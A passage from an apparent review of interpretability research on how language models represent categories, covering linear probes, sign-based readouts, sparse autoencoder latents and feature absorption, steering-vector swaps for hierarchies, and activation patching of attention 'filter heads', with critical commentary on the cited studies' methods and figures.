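| Hypernymy (second word more general) | dog, animal | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonymy (same meaning) | happy, joyful | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
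| None | dog, table | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The probes identified opposites most easily in every model, even though opposites occur in such similar contexts that their vectors are hardly further apart than those of synonyms. The information was spread broadly around the middle of each model, and no single layer stood out. The probes were sensitive to wording. With a new sentence, "A occurs with B", the average accuracy across Llama's layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47, although its best layer remained accurate.

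Hypernymy and hyponymy are the same relation read in opposite directions, so a probe that recognises direction should give the opposite label when the words are swapped. In Llama, swapping the words lowered accuracy from 0.88 to 0.81 for the hypernymy pairs but from 0.89 to 0.65 for the hyponymy pairs. The two smaller models showed a similar gap. Diera and Scherp conclude that models represent hierarchies with a bias towards hypernymy. However, the two sets contain different words, so the probe may have relied on some other property of the hyponymy pairs that stays the same when the words are swapped. Training a probe on both orders of a single set of pairs would distinguish between these explanations.

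### Reading 175 categories from plus and minus signs

A trained probe may be more than one needs. Nalagatla, in *Bag of Dims*, a 2026 paper from Amazon Web Services, reads categories from the signs of the individual numbers in a state vector. The study runs every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and records whether each number is positive or negative. For each of 175 categories, it then compares 50 example words with the whole vocabulary. If a share $p$ of the members is positive in some dimension, and a share $q$ of the other tokens, that dimension's AUC is

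$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1+p-q}{2}$$

or the same with $p$ and $q$ exchanged, if members tend to be negative. A dimension that is positive for 80% of fruits and 20% of other tokens has an AUC of 0.80, which was also the average for the best single dimension per category in Qwen 3.5-4B.

An AUC of 0.80 is less impressive than it sounds for so rare a class. In a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, this dimension would correctly mark 40 of 50 fruits and wrongly mark about 50,000 other tokens. Choosing the best of 2,560 dimensions also inflates the score. With 50 random words, the share of positives varies by about seven percentage points, so the best dimension should reach an AUC of roughly 0.62 by chance. Nalagatla ran this control with 100 random sets per model, and every real category scored above it.

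Combining dimensions raises the average AUC to 0.981, compared with 0.80 for a single dimension. The study selects the dimensions with an AUC of at least 0.75 and counts how many of a token's signs on them match the category's usual pattern, which requires no training. A trained linear probe reaches 0.9997, a gain of 0.018 over this count.

Part of this could be recognition of individual tokens. A better test puts a word with two meanings, such as "train", in two sentences, one for each meaning. The vehicle pattern matched 93% in the vehicle sense but only 45% in "train the network". Across 77 such words, the match was higher in the expected sentence 77–80% of the time in three models, but only 60% of the time in the largest, Qwen3-32B.

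Nalagatla also flipped the signs of a category's dimensions during a run, keeping the size of each number. Near the output, this lowered the logits of the category's words by between 5 and 24 on average, depending on the model. Flipping random dimensions, or those of another category, had almost no effect, so the output depends on the category's own dimensions at this stage. In Qwen3-32B, the flip lowered the logits at layer 60 of 64 but not at layer 48, where the category was equally readable.

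The paper concludes that individual dimensions work as independent binary registers and that learned directions add little, but the evidence also fits an ordinary category vector. If a fruit vector has a small positive or negative value in each of 1,000 dimensions, adding it to an activation makes the sign of each dimension slightly more likely to match the vector's, so counting the matching signs detects fruits well.

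### Why linear probes work at all

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the transformer architecture favours linear directions. An attention head's value and output matrices are linear, and so is the multiplication by the unembedding vectors. Anything the model reads through these operations must lie along the same directions in every context, because the weights do not change. To illustrate, they trained a small transformer on modular division with a non-linear network in place of the usual linear output layer. The model was about 95% accurate, but in some runs a linear probe on the same states was only about 20% accurate.

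They also predict that the vector for a class's name gives the direction for that class, so the vector for "animal" can serve as a probe for animals. In the animal task, 97.6% of attention heads in LLaMA3-8B mapped class names to vectors closer to members of their own class than to members of other classes. Sen Sharma and colleagues use their filter heads to build another probe that needs no training.

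Membership can also be a matter of degree. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) places each word on a scale defined by the direction from one group of words to its opposites, such as "soft" to "hard". Across 32 such scales, the positions of 360 words in two Llama models correlated with people's ratings, with correlations from 0.3 to just over 0.8.

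### From a sparse autoencoder to a labelled category

All these methods start from a category that someone has named. A sparse autoencoder instead learns directions from unlabelled activations. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the standard form:

$$f=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f$ holds the activations of the latents, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of the original vector $x$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction. The function ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so most latents can be inactive at any one time. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

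$$\text{loss}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

A larger $\lambda$ means fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ most active latents. In both cases, the training objective doesn't include meaning, so the latents are labeled after training.

The labelling procedure in *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) is typical. A language model reads the ten texts on which a latent is most active and describes what they have in common. It then uses this description to predict which of ten new texts activate the latent, five of which do. Sawmya and colleagues kept a label if its F1 score, which penalizes both missed texts and false alarms, was above 0.9. This threshold allows one false alarm and no misses. With only ten texts, a vague label can pass. A description that leads to the right prediction for 80% of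 texts has a 24% chance of being accepted.

Single latents are often worse detectors than simpler methods. Nalagatla compared the sign patterns with 16,000 latents that Google had trained for Gemma 3-4B. The best latent for each category had a mean AUC of 0.824, compared with 0.952 for the sign patterns. A trained combination of 20 latents reached 0.958. A sign pattern uses about 200 dimensions, so comparing it with one latent is somewhat unfair, but the result shows that a category seldom corresponds to a single latent.

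Diera and Scherp needed many more latents for their relations, and selected the 256, out of 32,768, that the Llama probe weighted most heavily. Adding the hypernymy latents to unrelated pairs increased the share that the probe classified as hypernymy by 69 percentage points. Setting them to zero in real hypernymy pairs changed a correct answer in 35% of cases. The figures for hyponymy were 75 points and 41%.

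Diera and Scherp interpret this as a second asymmetry, with hypernymy stored redundantly and hyponymy in fewer latents. But 35% and 41% are close, and the evidence for an asymmetry is mainly the probe's margin, which fell five times as much for hyponymy as for hypernymy. They also measured only the probe's answers, not the model's output. Since they chose the latents by the probe's weights, we would expect changing them to affect the probe.

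### Latents that respond to surface form

A latent that is active on "8-3", "5x3" and "3^2" could be responding to arithmetic or just to digits and symbols. A forum post, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, tested this in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 9B, using 241 sets of texts that express the same thing in different ways, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". For each topic and form, it looked for "specialist" latents, which are active on many texts of that kind and few texts on other topics.

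If the specialist latents detected meaning, they should be the same in every form. But the overlap between two forms' lists averaged only 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.18 in Gemma. Overlap here is the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so two lists of five score 0.11 if they share one latent and 0.25 if they share two. About a third of the pairs had no latents in common. The post concludes that the specialists mainly detect syntax.

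Random lists from thousands of latents would rarely overlap, so some specialists seem to respond to the topic. The full set of activations was also organised by topic, with an average cosine similarity in GPT-2 of 0.50 between texts on the same topic in different forms and 0.14 between texts on different topics. The topics were types of text such as mathematics, Python code and formal English, and the forms of the foreign phrases were Spanish, French and German. It is therefore uncertain how often a latent for a class of words, such as fruits, has the same problem. A researcher can check by testing the latent on fruit words in different sentences and languages, and on non-fruit words in the same sentences.

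### General latents that fall silent

A latent can also respond to the right meaning but miss some members of the category. Larger autoencoders often divide a category among several latents, so "mathematics" may become "algebra" and "geometry". Researchers call this feature splitting, and it does little harm if one finds all the parts. Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still exists but is inactive on certain members.

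An autoencoder's latent for a category can stay off for some members of that category because training penalises activity. Suppose that the model represents " dog" as the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length one, "animal" and "what distinguishes dogs from other animals". An autoencoder could use one latent for each, with a total activity of 2. Or it could use a single dog latent that points along the sum. That latent reconstructs the same vector with an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so training favours it. The animal latent then stays off for " dog" but remains active for other animals. This can happen in the geometry that Choe and colleagues found, where a specific category is its parent plus a perpendicular part.

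Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption in a toy model and then in real ones, using first letters as the category. In Gemma-2-2B, one latent was active on most tokens that begin with S, but on " short" a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction contained only a small component of "starts with S", but it was about five times as active as the first latent normally was, so it contributed a similar amount of that information. Disabling the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but had no significant effect after they removed the "starts with S" component from it.

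"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every autoencoder it tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not solve it. No autoencoder matched a linear probe at recognising first letters. The tests did not cover semantic classes, but absorption occurs because one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal", so semantic categories should be vulnerable too. An experimenter who disabled an animal latent and saw no change for " dog" might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the category there.

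### When category latents appear

Sawmya and colleagues used latents to follow academic subjects through training and across layers. Their texts were about 26,000 multiple-choice exam questions. They trained an autoencoder with 512 latents on the final state of each question in Pythia-12B and allowed only one latent to be active per question, so the autoencoder works much like a clustering method. They assigned a latent to a subject if its label was similar enough to the subject's name, which produced some odd matches, such as a latent labeled "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis" for chemistry.

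During the first 1,000 training steps, fewer than 3% of the labelled latents were active. The share rose at 5,000 steps and again by 20,000, fell by 32 percentage points by 30,000, and then rose by 56 points by 40,000. By the end of training at 143,000 steps, it was above 99%. Latents for physics, mathematics and law became active earlier than those for history, biology and chemistry.

These dates may be too late, because Sawmya and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the finished model and applied it to all the earlier versions. If an early version represented chemistry along a different direction, the chemistry latent would not detect it. Training a new probe on each version would avoid this problem. A change of directions explains the temporary fall more easily than a loss of knowledge does, although Sawmya and colleagues also consider a temporary slowdown in learning.

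The same difficulty affects the results for layers. Most subject latents were active in the first three layers, almost inactive in the middle, and active again in the last. Sawmya and colleagues describe the concepts as disappearing and returning. But Diera and Scherp trained a new probe for each layer and found most of the information around the middle. Nalagatla found that the dimensions that indicate a category overlap no more between layers than expected by chance. So the subjects can probably be read throughout the model, but along directions that change from layer to layer.

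Model size seemed to matter even more. The share of active latents rose from under 5% in the model with 160 million parameters to about 95% in the one with 410 million. To compare the models, Sawmya and colleagues had rotated the smaller models' states to match those of the largest as closely as possible. They found that the match in local structure was poor for the smallest model and improved sharply from 410 million parameters onwards. Some of the jump could therefore come from the better match rather than from new categories.

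## Adding category vectors to change what the model says

To test whether a model uses a category that a probe can read, a researcher can change the category inside the model and check whether the output changes with it. *Line of Sight* (2025) does this with models that describe images.

For categories, the edit is often a swap. It subtracts the old category's vector from the state $x$ and adds the new one's, both of length one, in proportion to the length of the state:

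$$x' = x + \beta\,\lVert x\rVert\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})$$

If $\beta$ is 0.085 and the two vectors are at right angles, the change is about 12% as long as the state. Subtracting the old vector weakens the old answer, while adding the new vector strengthens the new one. The subtraction also cancels whatever the two vectors have in common, so replacing France with Germany should have little effect on "is in Europe".

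A well-known early example, from 2023, is the "wedding" vector in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. Researchers ran the model on " weddings" and on a blank space, subtracted the second state from the first just before layer 16, and added the difference near the start of other texts. This lowered the model's perplexity by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and changed it by less than 1% on sentences about shipping. Typing "weddings" in front of the text lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences by about as much but raised it by 13% on the shipping sentences, so adding the vector did more than insert a word.

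However, the wedding vector raised the probabilities of wedding-related words unevenly. After "I'm excited because I'm going to a", the token " wedding" accounted for over 30 times as much of the change in the output distribution as the second-largest contributor, " br", which begins " bridal".

### From a child to its parent

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, by Sakata, Ito and colleagues, tests the swap on whole hierarchies. They use a method called Linear Hierarchical Encoding to look for category vectors in the middle layers, whereas Park, Choe and colleagues took theirs from the unembedding vectors.

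The method starts from prompts that pair a child with its parent, such as Paris with France. In Llama 3.1 8B, $s$ is the state at the last token of "Paris" at layer 12, and $o$ is the average state over the tokens of "France" at layer 21. The second depends on the first because attention heads can read from "Paris" while the model processes "France". Sakata and colleagues approximate this dependence with a linear map:

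$$o \approx W s + b$$

They don't fit $W$ to pairs of states, as one would in a regression. For each of eight training examples, they calculate how every number in $o$ responds to a small change in $s$, and then average the results. Running the map backwards gives a vector for each parent $c$:

$$v_c \;\propto\; \text{average over children } n \text{ of } c \text{ of } \; W^{\dagger}(o_n - b)$$

$W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$ that leaves out the directions that $W$ shrinks almost to zero. Suppose $W$ doubles the first number of the child's state and multiplies the second by 0.01. An exact inverse would multiply the second number by 100, so a tiny error in the parent's state would dominate the result. The approximate inverse drops the second number instead. For Llama 3.1 8B, it keeps 160 of 4,096 directions.

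The hierarchies cover locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics. For example, Lionel Messi is a soccer player and so an athlete, and a panther belongs to the Carnivora and so to the mammals. The models are Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. The tests include only relations that the model gets right in a multiple-choice question.

Sakata and colleagues fitted a separate map for each level of each domain and held out entire branches for testing, which is the stricter kind of probe test. In the location domain, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. The vector for Japan still comes from the model's own state at the word "Japan", so it is not a blind guess.

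### How often the swap works

To decode a parent, the method picks the one whose vector has the largest inner product with the child's state. To steer, it applies the swap to the child's last token at every layer. Steering succeeds if the new parent becomes more probable than the old one. These are the averages over the five domains in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Source of the vectors | Parent decoded correctly | Steering succeeded |
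|---|---|---|
| Average state of each parent's children | 40% | 16% |
| Support vector machine | 55% | 35% |
| Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 75% | 56% |
| Random directions of the same length | – | 0.14% |

A support vector machine is a linear classifier that maximizes the gap between classes. Because it can't predict a parent absent from its training data, Sakata and colleagues added some of the test data to its training. This gave it an advantage, but Linear Hierarchical Encoding still did better. Outperforming random directions is much easier, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only 0.016 with any relevant direction.

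The success criterion is also fairly lenient, because a third parent can remain more probable than both. In a related test with the same model, the intended parent ranked first among the options in 31% of cases after the swap, up from 1%. The swap also had side effects. When Sakata and colleagues applied it to an item that belonged to neither parent, the model gave wrong answers to 21% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

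The swap works much better in early layers. It succeeded 40% of the time when limited to layers 1–10, but only 4% when limited to layers 12–21, even though the vectors describe states at layer 12. By then, attention heads have probably copied the relevant information from the child to later positions, which the swap doesn't change. A researcher who steered only at the layer where decoding works best might conclude that the category had no effect.

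### Readable but hard to steer

Decoding and steering success often differ, most clearly in Qwen3 14B. This table gives both for three of the domains, using only examples that all four models answered correctly:

| Model | Locations: decoded / steered | Persons: decoded / steered | Organisms: decoded / steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% / 63% | 92% / 69% | 90% / 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% / 65% | 88% / 64% | 75% / 53% |
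| Qwen3 8B | 77% / 55% | 92% / 46% | 81% / 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76% / 55% | 85% / 25% | 80% / 12% |

One can read an organism's class about as well in Qwen3 14B as in Llama 3.1 8B, but the swap rarely changes Qwen's answer. Research topics are hard to steer in all four models, with success rates of 12–19%.

Sakata and colleagues think this information can be decoded but is barely used along the directions they found. But the gap depends partly on the prompt. The figures above come from multiple-choice questions. With plain sentences of the form "Tokyo is part of", average steering success in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 56% to 80%, while decoding rose only from 75% to 79%. In Qwen3 14B, even steering with vectors made by simple averaging worked for 54% of organisms with plain sentences, compared with 15% in the multiple-choice format. Low steering success in one format is therefore weak evidence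 that a model doesn't use a category.

Decoding also transfers between domains better than steering does. When a map fitted on organisations is applied to persons, for example, decoding often still works but steering mostly fails. In Llama 3.1 8B, using a single map for all domains instead of separate maps lowered decoding accuracy from 75% to 66% and steering from 56% to 36%. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the directions that affect predictions differ between domains.

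Part of the difference may come from the tests. Decoding requires only that the right parent score higher than the others. Suppose a map from another domain produces a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the direction that later layers respond to. The right parent can still score highest, but a swap of the usual length would have only 30% of the usual effect along that direction. The transferred vectors would then need to be longer, which would also increase their side effects.

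Sakata and colleagues also argue that the domains arrange their category vectors in similar shapes. They treated each domain's vectors as a cloud of points and recorded the distances at which the points merge into clusters and loops. Two domains differed by 1.88 on average, compared with 4.87 for a domain and a control. But most of the controls used noun states taken directly from the model, whereas every category vector had passed through an inverse map and had length one. That shared processing could explain some of the similarity between domains.

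Steering may also fail because the steering direction doesn't line up with the unembedding vectors. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives this explanation for five families of factual concepts in Gemma-2-2B that a non-linear probe could read at layer 15, although steering there had no effect. Such misalignment may explain many failures at later layers. But alignment can't be a general requirement, because swaps in Llama 3.1 8B worked best in the first ten layers, and many later layers can still transform an edit made that early.

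For vectors made from average differences, the spread of the training examples also matters. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the differences between pairs of examples point in similar directions, and when the two classes separate clearly along the average difference. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also reports that separation predicts how well steering works, but notes that this is a correlation and the model may not use the separation.

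One reason for the spread is that the same context changes different words differently. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared the states of about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in sentences that emphasise, for example, the word's conceptual category. The shifts typically pointed 38 to 50 degrees away from their average direction, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated shifts. A single vector therefore captures a good part of the change but misses the part specific to each word. The shifts for concrete words were closer to the average than those for abstract ones, so a vector for fruits might work more evenly than one for virtues, though Hu and colleagues didn't test this by steering.

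### Moving Tokyo to France

If a model represents a hierarchy, changing an item's parent should also change its more distant ancestors wherever the old and new branches differ. For example, if a swap moves Tokyo from Japan to France, the model should place Tokyo in Western Europe and in Europe. If the swap moves Tokyo to China instead, the model should still place it in Eastern Asia and in Asia.

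Sakata and colleagues tested this by editing only the direct parent and then asking about each ancestor in a separate prompt. These are the results for locations in Llama 3.1 8B, with Tokyo as the illustration:

| Swap | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the region (Japan to China) | 42% changed | 85% kept | 85% kept |
| To another region of the continent (Japan to Turkey) | 32% changed | 55% changed | 85% kept |
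| To another continent (Japan to France) | 30% changed | 56% changed | 63% changed |

In one successful case, a swap moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, and the model then favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia. The swap of Tokyo to France failed, and the model still preferred Japan. Across all five domains, 35% of the required changes succeeded, and in 86% of the failures the top answer was the same as before.

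The "kept" figures are less impressive than the "changed" ones, because an edit that does nothing also keeps the old answers. The vectors made by simple averaging had slightly higher "kept" figures, 86–87%, but produced far fewer changes.

In the last row of the table, the continent changed in 63% of cases and the country in only 30%, so in at least 33% of cases the continent changed but the country didn't. The model can't have derived the new continent from a new country in those cases. A simpler explanation is that the vector for France already contains a component for Europe, just as the vector for a specific category contains the vector for the general one in Park, Choe and colleagues' geometry. Subtracting Japan and adding France would then also subtract Asia and add Europe. Subtracting Japan and adding China would cancel the Asia component they share, which fits the first row.

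The experiment is therefore better evidence for a hierarchical arrangement of the vectors than for step-by-step inference. Sakata and colleagues also write that their results do not show a change passing through each ancestor in turn.

### Combining a country with a relation

The options prompt contains the phrase "the fruit", and a factual question such as "What is the capital of China?" also has two parts, an entity (China) and a relation (capital) that determines the class of the answer. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to change the entity and the relation, separately and together, in Gemma 2 2B.

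They used sparse autoencoders at every layer. For each prompt, they listed the five most active latents at each token and linked two latents in neighbouring layers if their activity over the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They discarded latents that were active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining latents formed connected groups, which they call components or modules, such as one for China and one for capital cities.

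Removing a module shows what it contributes. When prompted for the capital of China, the model gave " Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China module, its top answers were capitals of other countries (" Madrid" at 39%, " Warsaw" at 10% and " Rome" at 9.5%). Without the capital module, its top tokens included " China", " Beijing" and " Shanghai", which all relate to China but are not all capitals.

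Deng and colleagues then removed one module and amplified another. Asked about the currency of China, the model answered " English" with a probability of 96% when they replaced China with Nigeria and currency with language. With Nigeria and capital, its top answer was " Abuja", at 70%. The table shows how often the model gave the answer to the substituted question:

| Task | New entity or word | New relation | Both |
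|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Forms of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Using only the most influential latent from each module lowered the results for countries to 83%, 83% and 75%. This supports the previous section's view that a single latent rarely represents a whole category or concept.

These success rates are somewhat optimistic, because Deng and colleagues chose the country and relation modules partly by how removing them changed the answers, and they report results at the steering strength that worked best. Country steering succeeded 96% of the time at a strength of 0.10, but only 54% at 0.20 and 22% at 0.25. However, they found the modules with statements like "The capital city of Peru is Lima" and tested them with direct questions, so the modules also worked with a different wording.

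Steering worked worst for relations whose answers form no clear class, and it never worked for "synonym" or "antonym". Deng and colleagues point out that capitals and French words are recognisable sets of tokens that a module can promote, whereas almost any word can be the antonym of another.

They also tried the biological class, order and family of 26 animals. Gemma could not answer questions about these reliably, and steering worked poorly. But for a given species, the module for its class was generally part of the module for its order, which was part of the module for its family. More specific categories used the general category's latents plus some others.

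### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Deng and colleagues found that the automatic labels of latents were often unreliable. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) extend this to a general criticism of steering with latents in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They repeated Anthropic's published Claude 3 Sonnet experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with 32,768 latents per layer.

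Amplifying a latent again changed what the model wrote about. A latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Given the prompt "My favorite drink is", the model wrote about a margarita without amplification and about coffee when this latent was amplified.

Other latents had effects that did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues strongly suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", avoiding those letters but keeping the meaning.

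A latent for tennis changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A latent for pigeons changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at every strength reported. A latent for coffee and health made the model say "coffee" at a strength of 5 but "hot tea" at 6, and at 8 the model's grammar began to break down.

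Ronge and colleagues treat the tennis and pigeon cases as unexplained. Both could result from a category vector that promotes some members of the category more than others. Suppose baseball starts at 40%, soccer at 20% and tennis at 5%, and each unit of strength raises soccer's logit by 1 and tennis's by 2 but leaves baseball's unchanged. Soccer is then the most likely at strength 1, and tennis at strength 2. Ronge and colleagues also show only one sampled continuation per setting, so chance could account for some of the switches. Recording the logits of many sports or birds would settle this.

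Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the explanation. A label based on the texts that activate a latent doesn't reliably predict what amplifying that latent will do. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's researchers had already described such labels as hypotheses in 2024. The critique presents selected examples and doesn't estimate how many latents fail, but it shows that anyone steering towards a category has to test each latent's effect on the output.

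### Control and normal use

A successful edit shows that a direction is sufficient to change the output, but not that the model uses that direction when it runs unedited. For example, adding the unembedding vector of " wedding" to the final state of any prompt can make the model output "wedding", but this doesn't show what normally leads the model to produce text about weddings. Clamping the "dog" neuron has the same limitation.

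*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes a "control handle" from a variable that the model itself computes with. To show that a direction is such a variable, the paper calls for evidence that the direction works in new settings, that its effect is specific, and ideally that edits to it combine properly with the model's other computations.

The country modules do fairly well by these standards. They worked with new wordings and could be combined with the relation modules, and removing them left accuracy at 93% on translation and 100% on verb forms. Removing the China module also stopped the model from answering "Beijing", which is evidence that the model normally uses that module, and adding a vector can't provide such evidence. The evidence for the parent vectors from Linear Hierarchical Encoding is weaker. They steer well within a domain and produce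 some of the right changes in distant ancestors, but they transfer poorly to other domains and change a fifth of unrelated answers.

A failed edit is just as hard to interpret. The vector may have been too short, or added in the wrong layer or at a position the model had already finished using, as the drop from 40% to 4% between early and middle layers suggests. Copying a whole state from another ordinary run at least avoids the need to choose a direction and a strength.

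## Swapping activations between prompts to find where a category is used

Activation patching takes a state from one ordinary run of a model and puts it into another. The two prompts have to differ in a controlled way. Suppose a source prompt lists "Cherry, Knife, Pen, Ambulance" and then asks for the fruit, while a destination prompt lists "Binder, Peach, Watch, Scooter, Phone" and then asks for the vehicle. Sen Sharma and colleagues use these lists, and the experiment has four steps:

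1. In the source run, the researcher runs the model on the first prompt and stores the state of interest, such as the residual stream at the final colon in layer 40.
2. In the destination run, the researcher runs the model on the second prompt and records the logits.
3. In the patched run, the researcher repeats the second prompt but replaces the state at the same place with the stored one. The later layers then compute as usual.
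4. A metric compares the logits of the last two runs.

The new answer shows what the state carried:

| Answer after the patch | What the copied state carried |
|---|---|
| " Scooter" | Nothing that changes the answer |
| " Peach" | The request for a fruit |
| " Cherry" | The finished answer |
| " Binder" | The position of the answer, since "Cherry" came first in its list |

In Llama-70B, which has 80 layers, the effect of patching the whole residual stream at the last two tokens depended on the layer. Patching between about layers 30 and 55 made the item corresponding to " Peach" the most likely one, and the model chose it in about 70% of cases. It also made the item in the old answer's position slightly more likely. Patching after layer 60 transferred the finished answer. The model therefore seems to apply the request for a fruit in the middle layers, but patching the whole residual stream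 replaces too much at once to show which components do this.

### Moving a single query

Sen Sharma and colleagues next copied only the query vector of one attention head at the final colon. The keys and values still come from the destination list, so the head can only attend to items in that list. Head 19 in layer 35 normally attends to the vehicle when the prompt asks for one. With the query from the fruit prompt, it attends to the fruit instead.

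On its own, this query raised the fruit's logit by about 3.5, and most of the other heads they eventually selected raised it by less than 0.2. One head rarely changes the answer, because the others still have their queries for a vehicle. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a mask that has a value $m_h$ of 0 or 1 for every head $h$ in the model and determines which queries to replace:

$$q_h \leftarrow m_h\,q_h^{\text{source}} + (1-m_h)\,q_h^{\text{destination}}$$

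$$\text{loss} = -z_{\text{target}} + \bar z_{\text{other items}} + 0.02\sum_h m_h$$

Here $z_{\text{target}}$ is the logit of the destination item that meets the source's condition, and $\bar z$ is the average logit of the other items. The last term keeps the number of heads small, since a head is worth including only if it increases the target's lead by more than 0.02. Training on 1,024 examples selected 79 filter heads, less than 2% of the model's heads. The loss doesn't include attention patterns, yet the selected heads together attended mainly to the items that met the condition.

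### What the heads can filter for

The causality score is the share of examples in which the model ranks the target above every other item in the list after the patch. Sen Sharma and colleagues usually scored 512 examples that the model had answered correctly without a patch. Patching 79 random heads gave a score of 0.00. They found the heads with questions about types of object, then tested the same heads on other conditions:

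| Condition | Llama-70B | Rise in the target's logit | Gemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of object ("the fruit") | 0.863 | 9.03 | 0.824 |
| Profession ("an actor") | 0.836 | 7.33 | 0.770 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 7.02 | 0.410 |
| Nationality | 0.504 | 5.04 | 0.305 |
| Rhyme ("rhymes with glue") | 0.041 | 0.65 | 0.018 |

The result for professions makes it unlikely that the mask just fitted the training lists. The low score for rhymes suggests that the heads compare meanings rather than arbitrary properties of words. Their attention patterns also did not pick out the right items when the condition was about the number of letters or alphabetical order.

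Nationality may be harder because the model has to recall that Jet Li is from China before a head can find this at the name. Adding "Recall the nationality of these people" before the list raised the score from 0.504 to 0.625. A similar prefix raised the landmark score from 0.576 to 0.670.

The Llama score for objects stayed close to 0.8 with seven wrong items in the list. In Gemma, queries also worked across English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, with scores between 0.76 and 0.85 for every language combination. The smaller Llama-8B and Gemma-9B also had filter heads, which scored 0.826 and 0.856 on objects.

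Two choices in the method raised these scores. The main tests patched the last two tokens, because the model may start filtering at "Answer", before it reaches the colon. Patching only the colon gave 0.819 on objects. Sen Sharma and colleagues also averaged the query over versions of the source prompt with the answer in different positions, which added 7 to 10 points. Without averaging, the patch sometimes made the model choose the item in the same position as the source prompt's answer.

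### A condition or a remembered answer

A query from the fruit prompt might contain "cherry" instead of "is a fruit" and still match " Peach" better than " Watch", since cherries resemble peaches. Sen Sharma and colleagues ruled this out as the main explanation by using source lists with no valid answer, in this case no fruit. The query still produced a score of 0.80.

To test the keys as well as the query, they patched the query and also swapped the keys of the target and an unrelated item, so that " Peach" had the key of " Watch" and vice versa. The heads then attended to " Watch", and the model chose the unrelated item in 78.3% of cases. The key at " Watch" now matched the query, but the values had not been swapped, so the heads still collected information about a watch from that position. The keys therefore carry the class that the query looks for.

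Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" gives a query that works like "fruit or vehicle". This follows from the formula for attention, because the score for an item with key $k$ is a sum:

$$(q_{\text{fruit}} + q_{\text{vehicle}})\cdot k = q_{\text{fruit}}\cdot k + q_{\text{vehicle}}\cdot k$$

An item that matches either query gets a high score. In a third prompt asking for something else, the combined query made the model choose the matching item in 65% of cases. Each list contained only one matching item, so the test doesn't show whether the heads would treat a fruit and a vehicle equally.

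The same comparison can serve as a probe without any training. A researcher collects a head's query $q_c$ for each class $c$ and assigns a state $x$ to the class with the highest score:

$$\hat c = \arg\max_c\; q_c\cdot W_K\,x$$

$W_K$ is the matrix that the head uses to compute keys. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this with head 19 of layer 35 on 238 objects from 16 classes and report that it classified them well. Unlike an ordinary probe, this one identifies the class using directions that the model itself uses to select an item.

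The heads' contribution to the residual stream is less clear. When Sen Sharma and colleagues patched the heads' outputs instead of their queries, the logits rose both for the item selected in the source prompt and for the item in the same position in the destination list. The heads may write the item's identity and its position. But an earlier filter head could instead pass the request to a later one, which would then select the item again.

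### Which tasks need filter heads

The patches show that these heads can control the answer. To test whether the model needs them, Sen Sharma and colleagues let the heads attend only to the marker at the start of the text, so that they could not collect anything from the list. They selected a separate set of heads for each task and tested examples that the intact model answered correctly:

| Task | Heads disabled | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
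|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item of a given class | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give its letter in a multiple-choice list | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first item of the class | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last item of the class | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the items of the class | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether the list contains one | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

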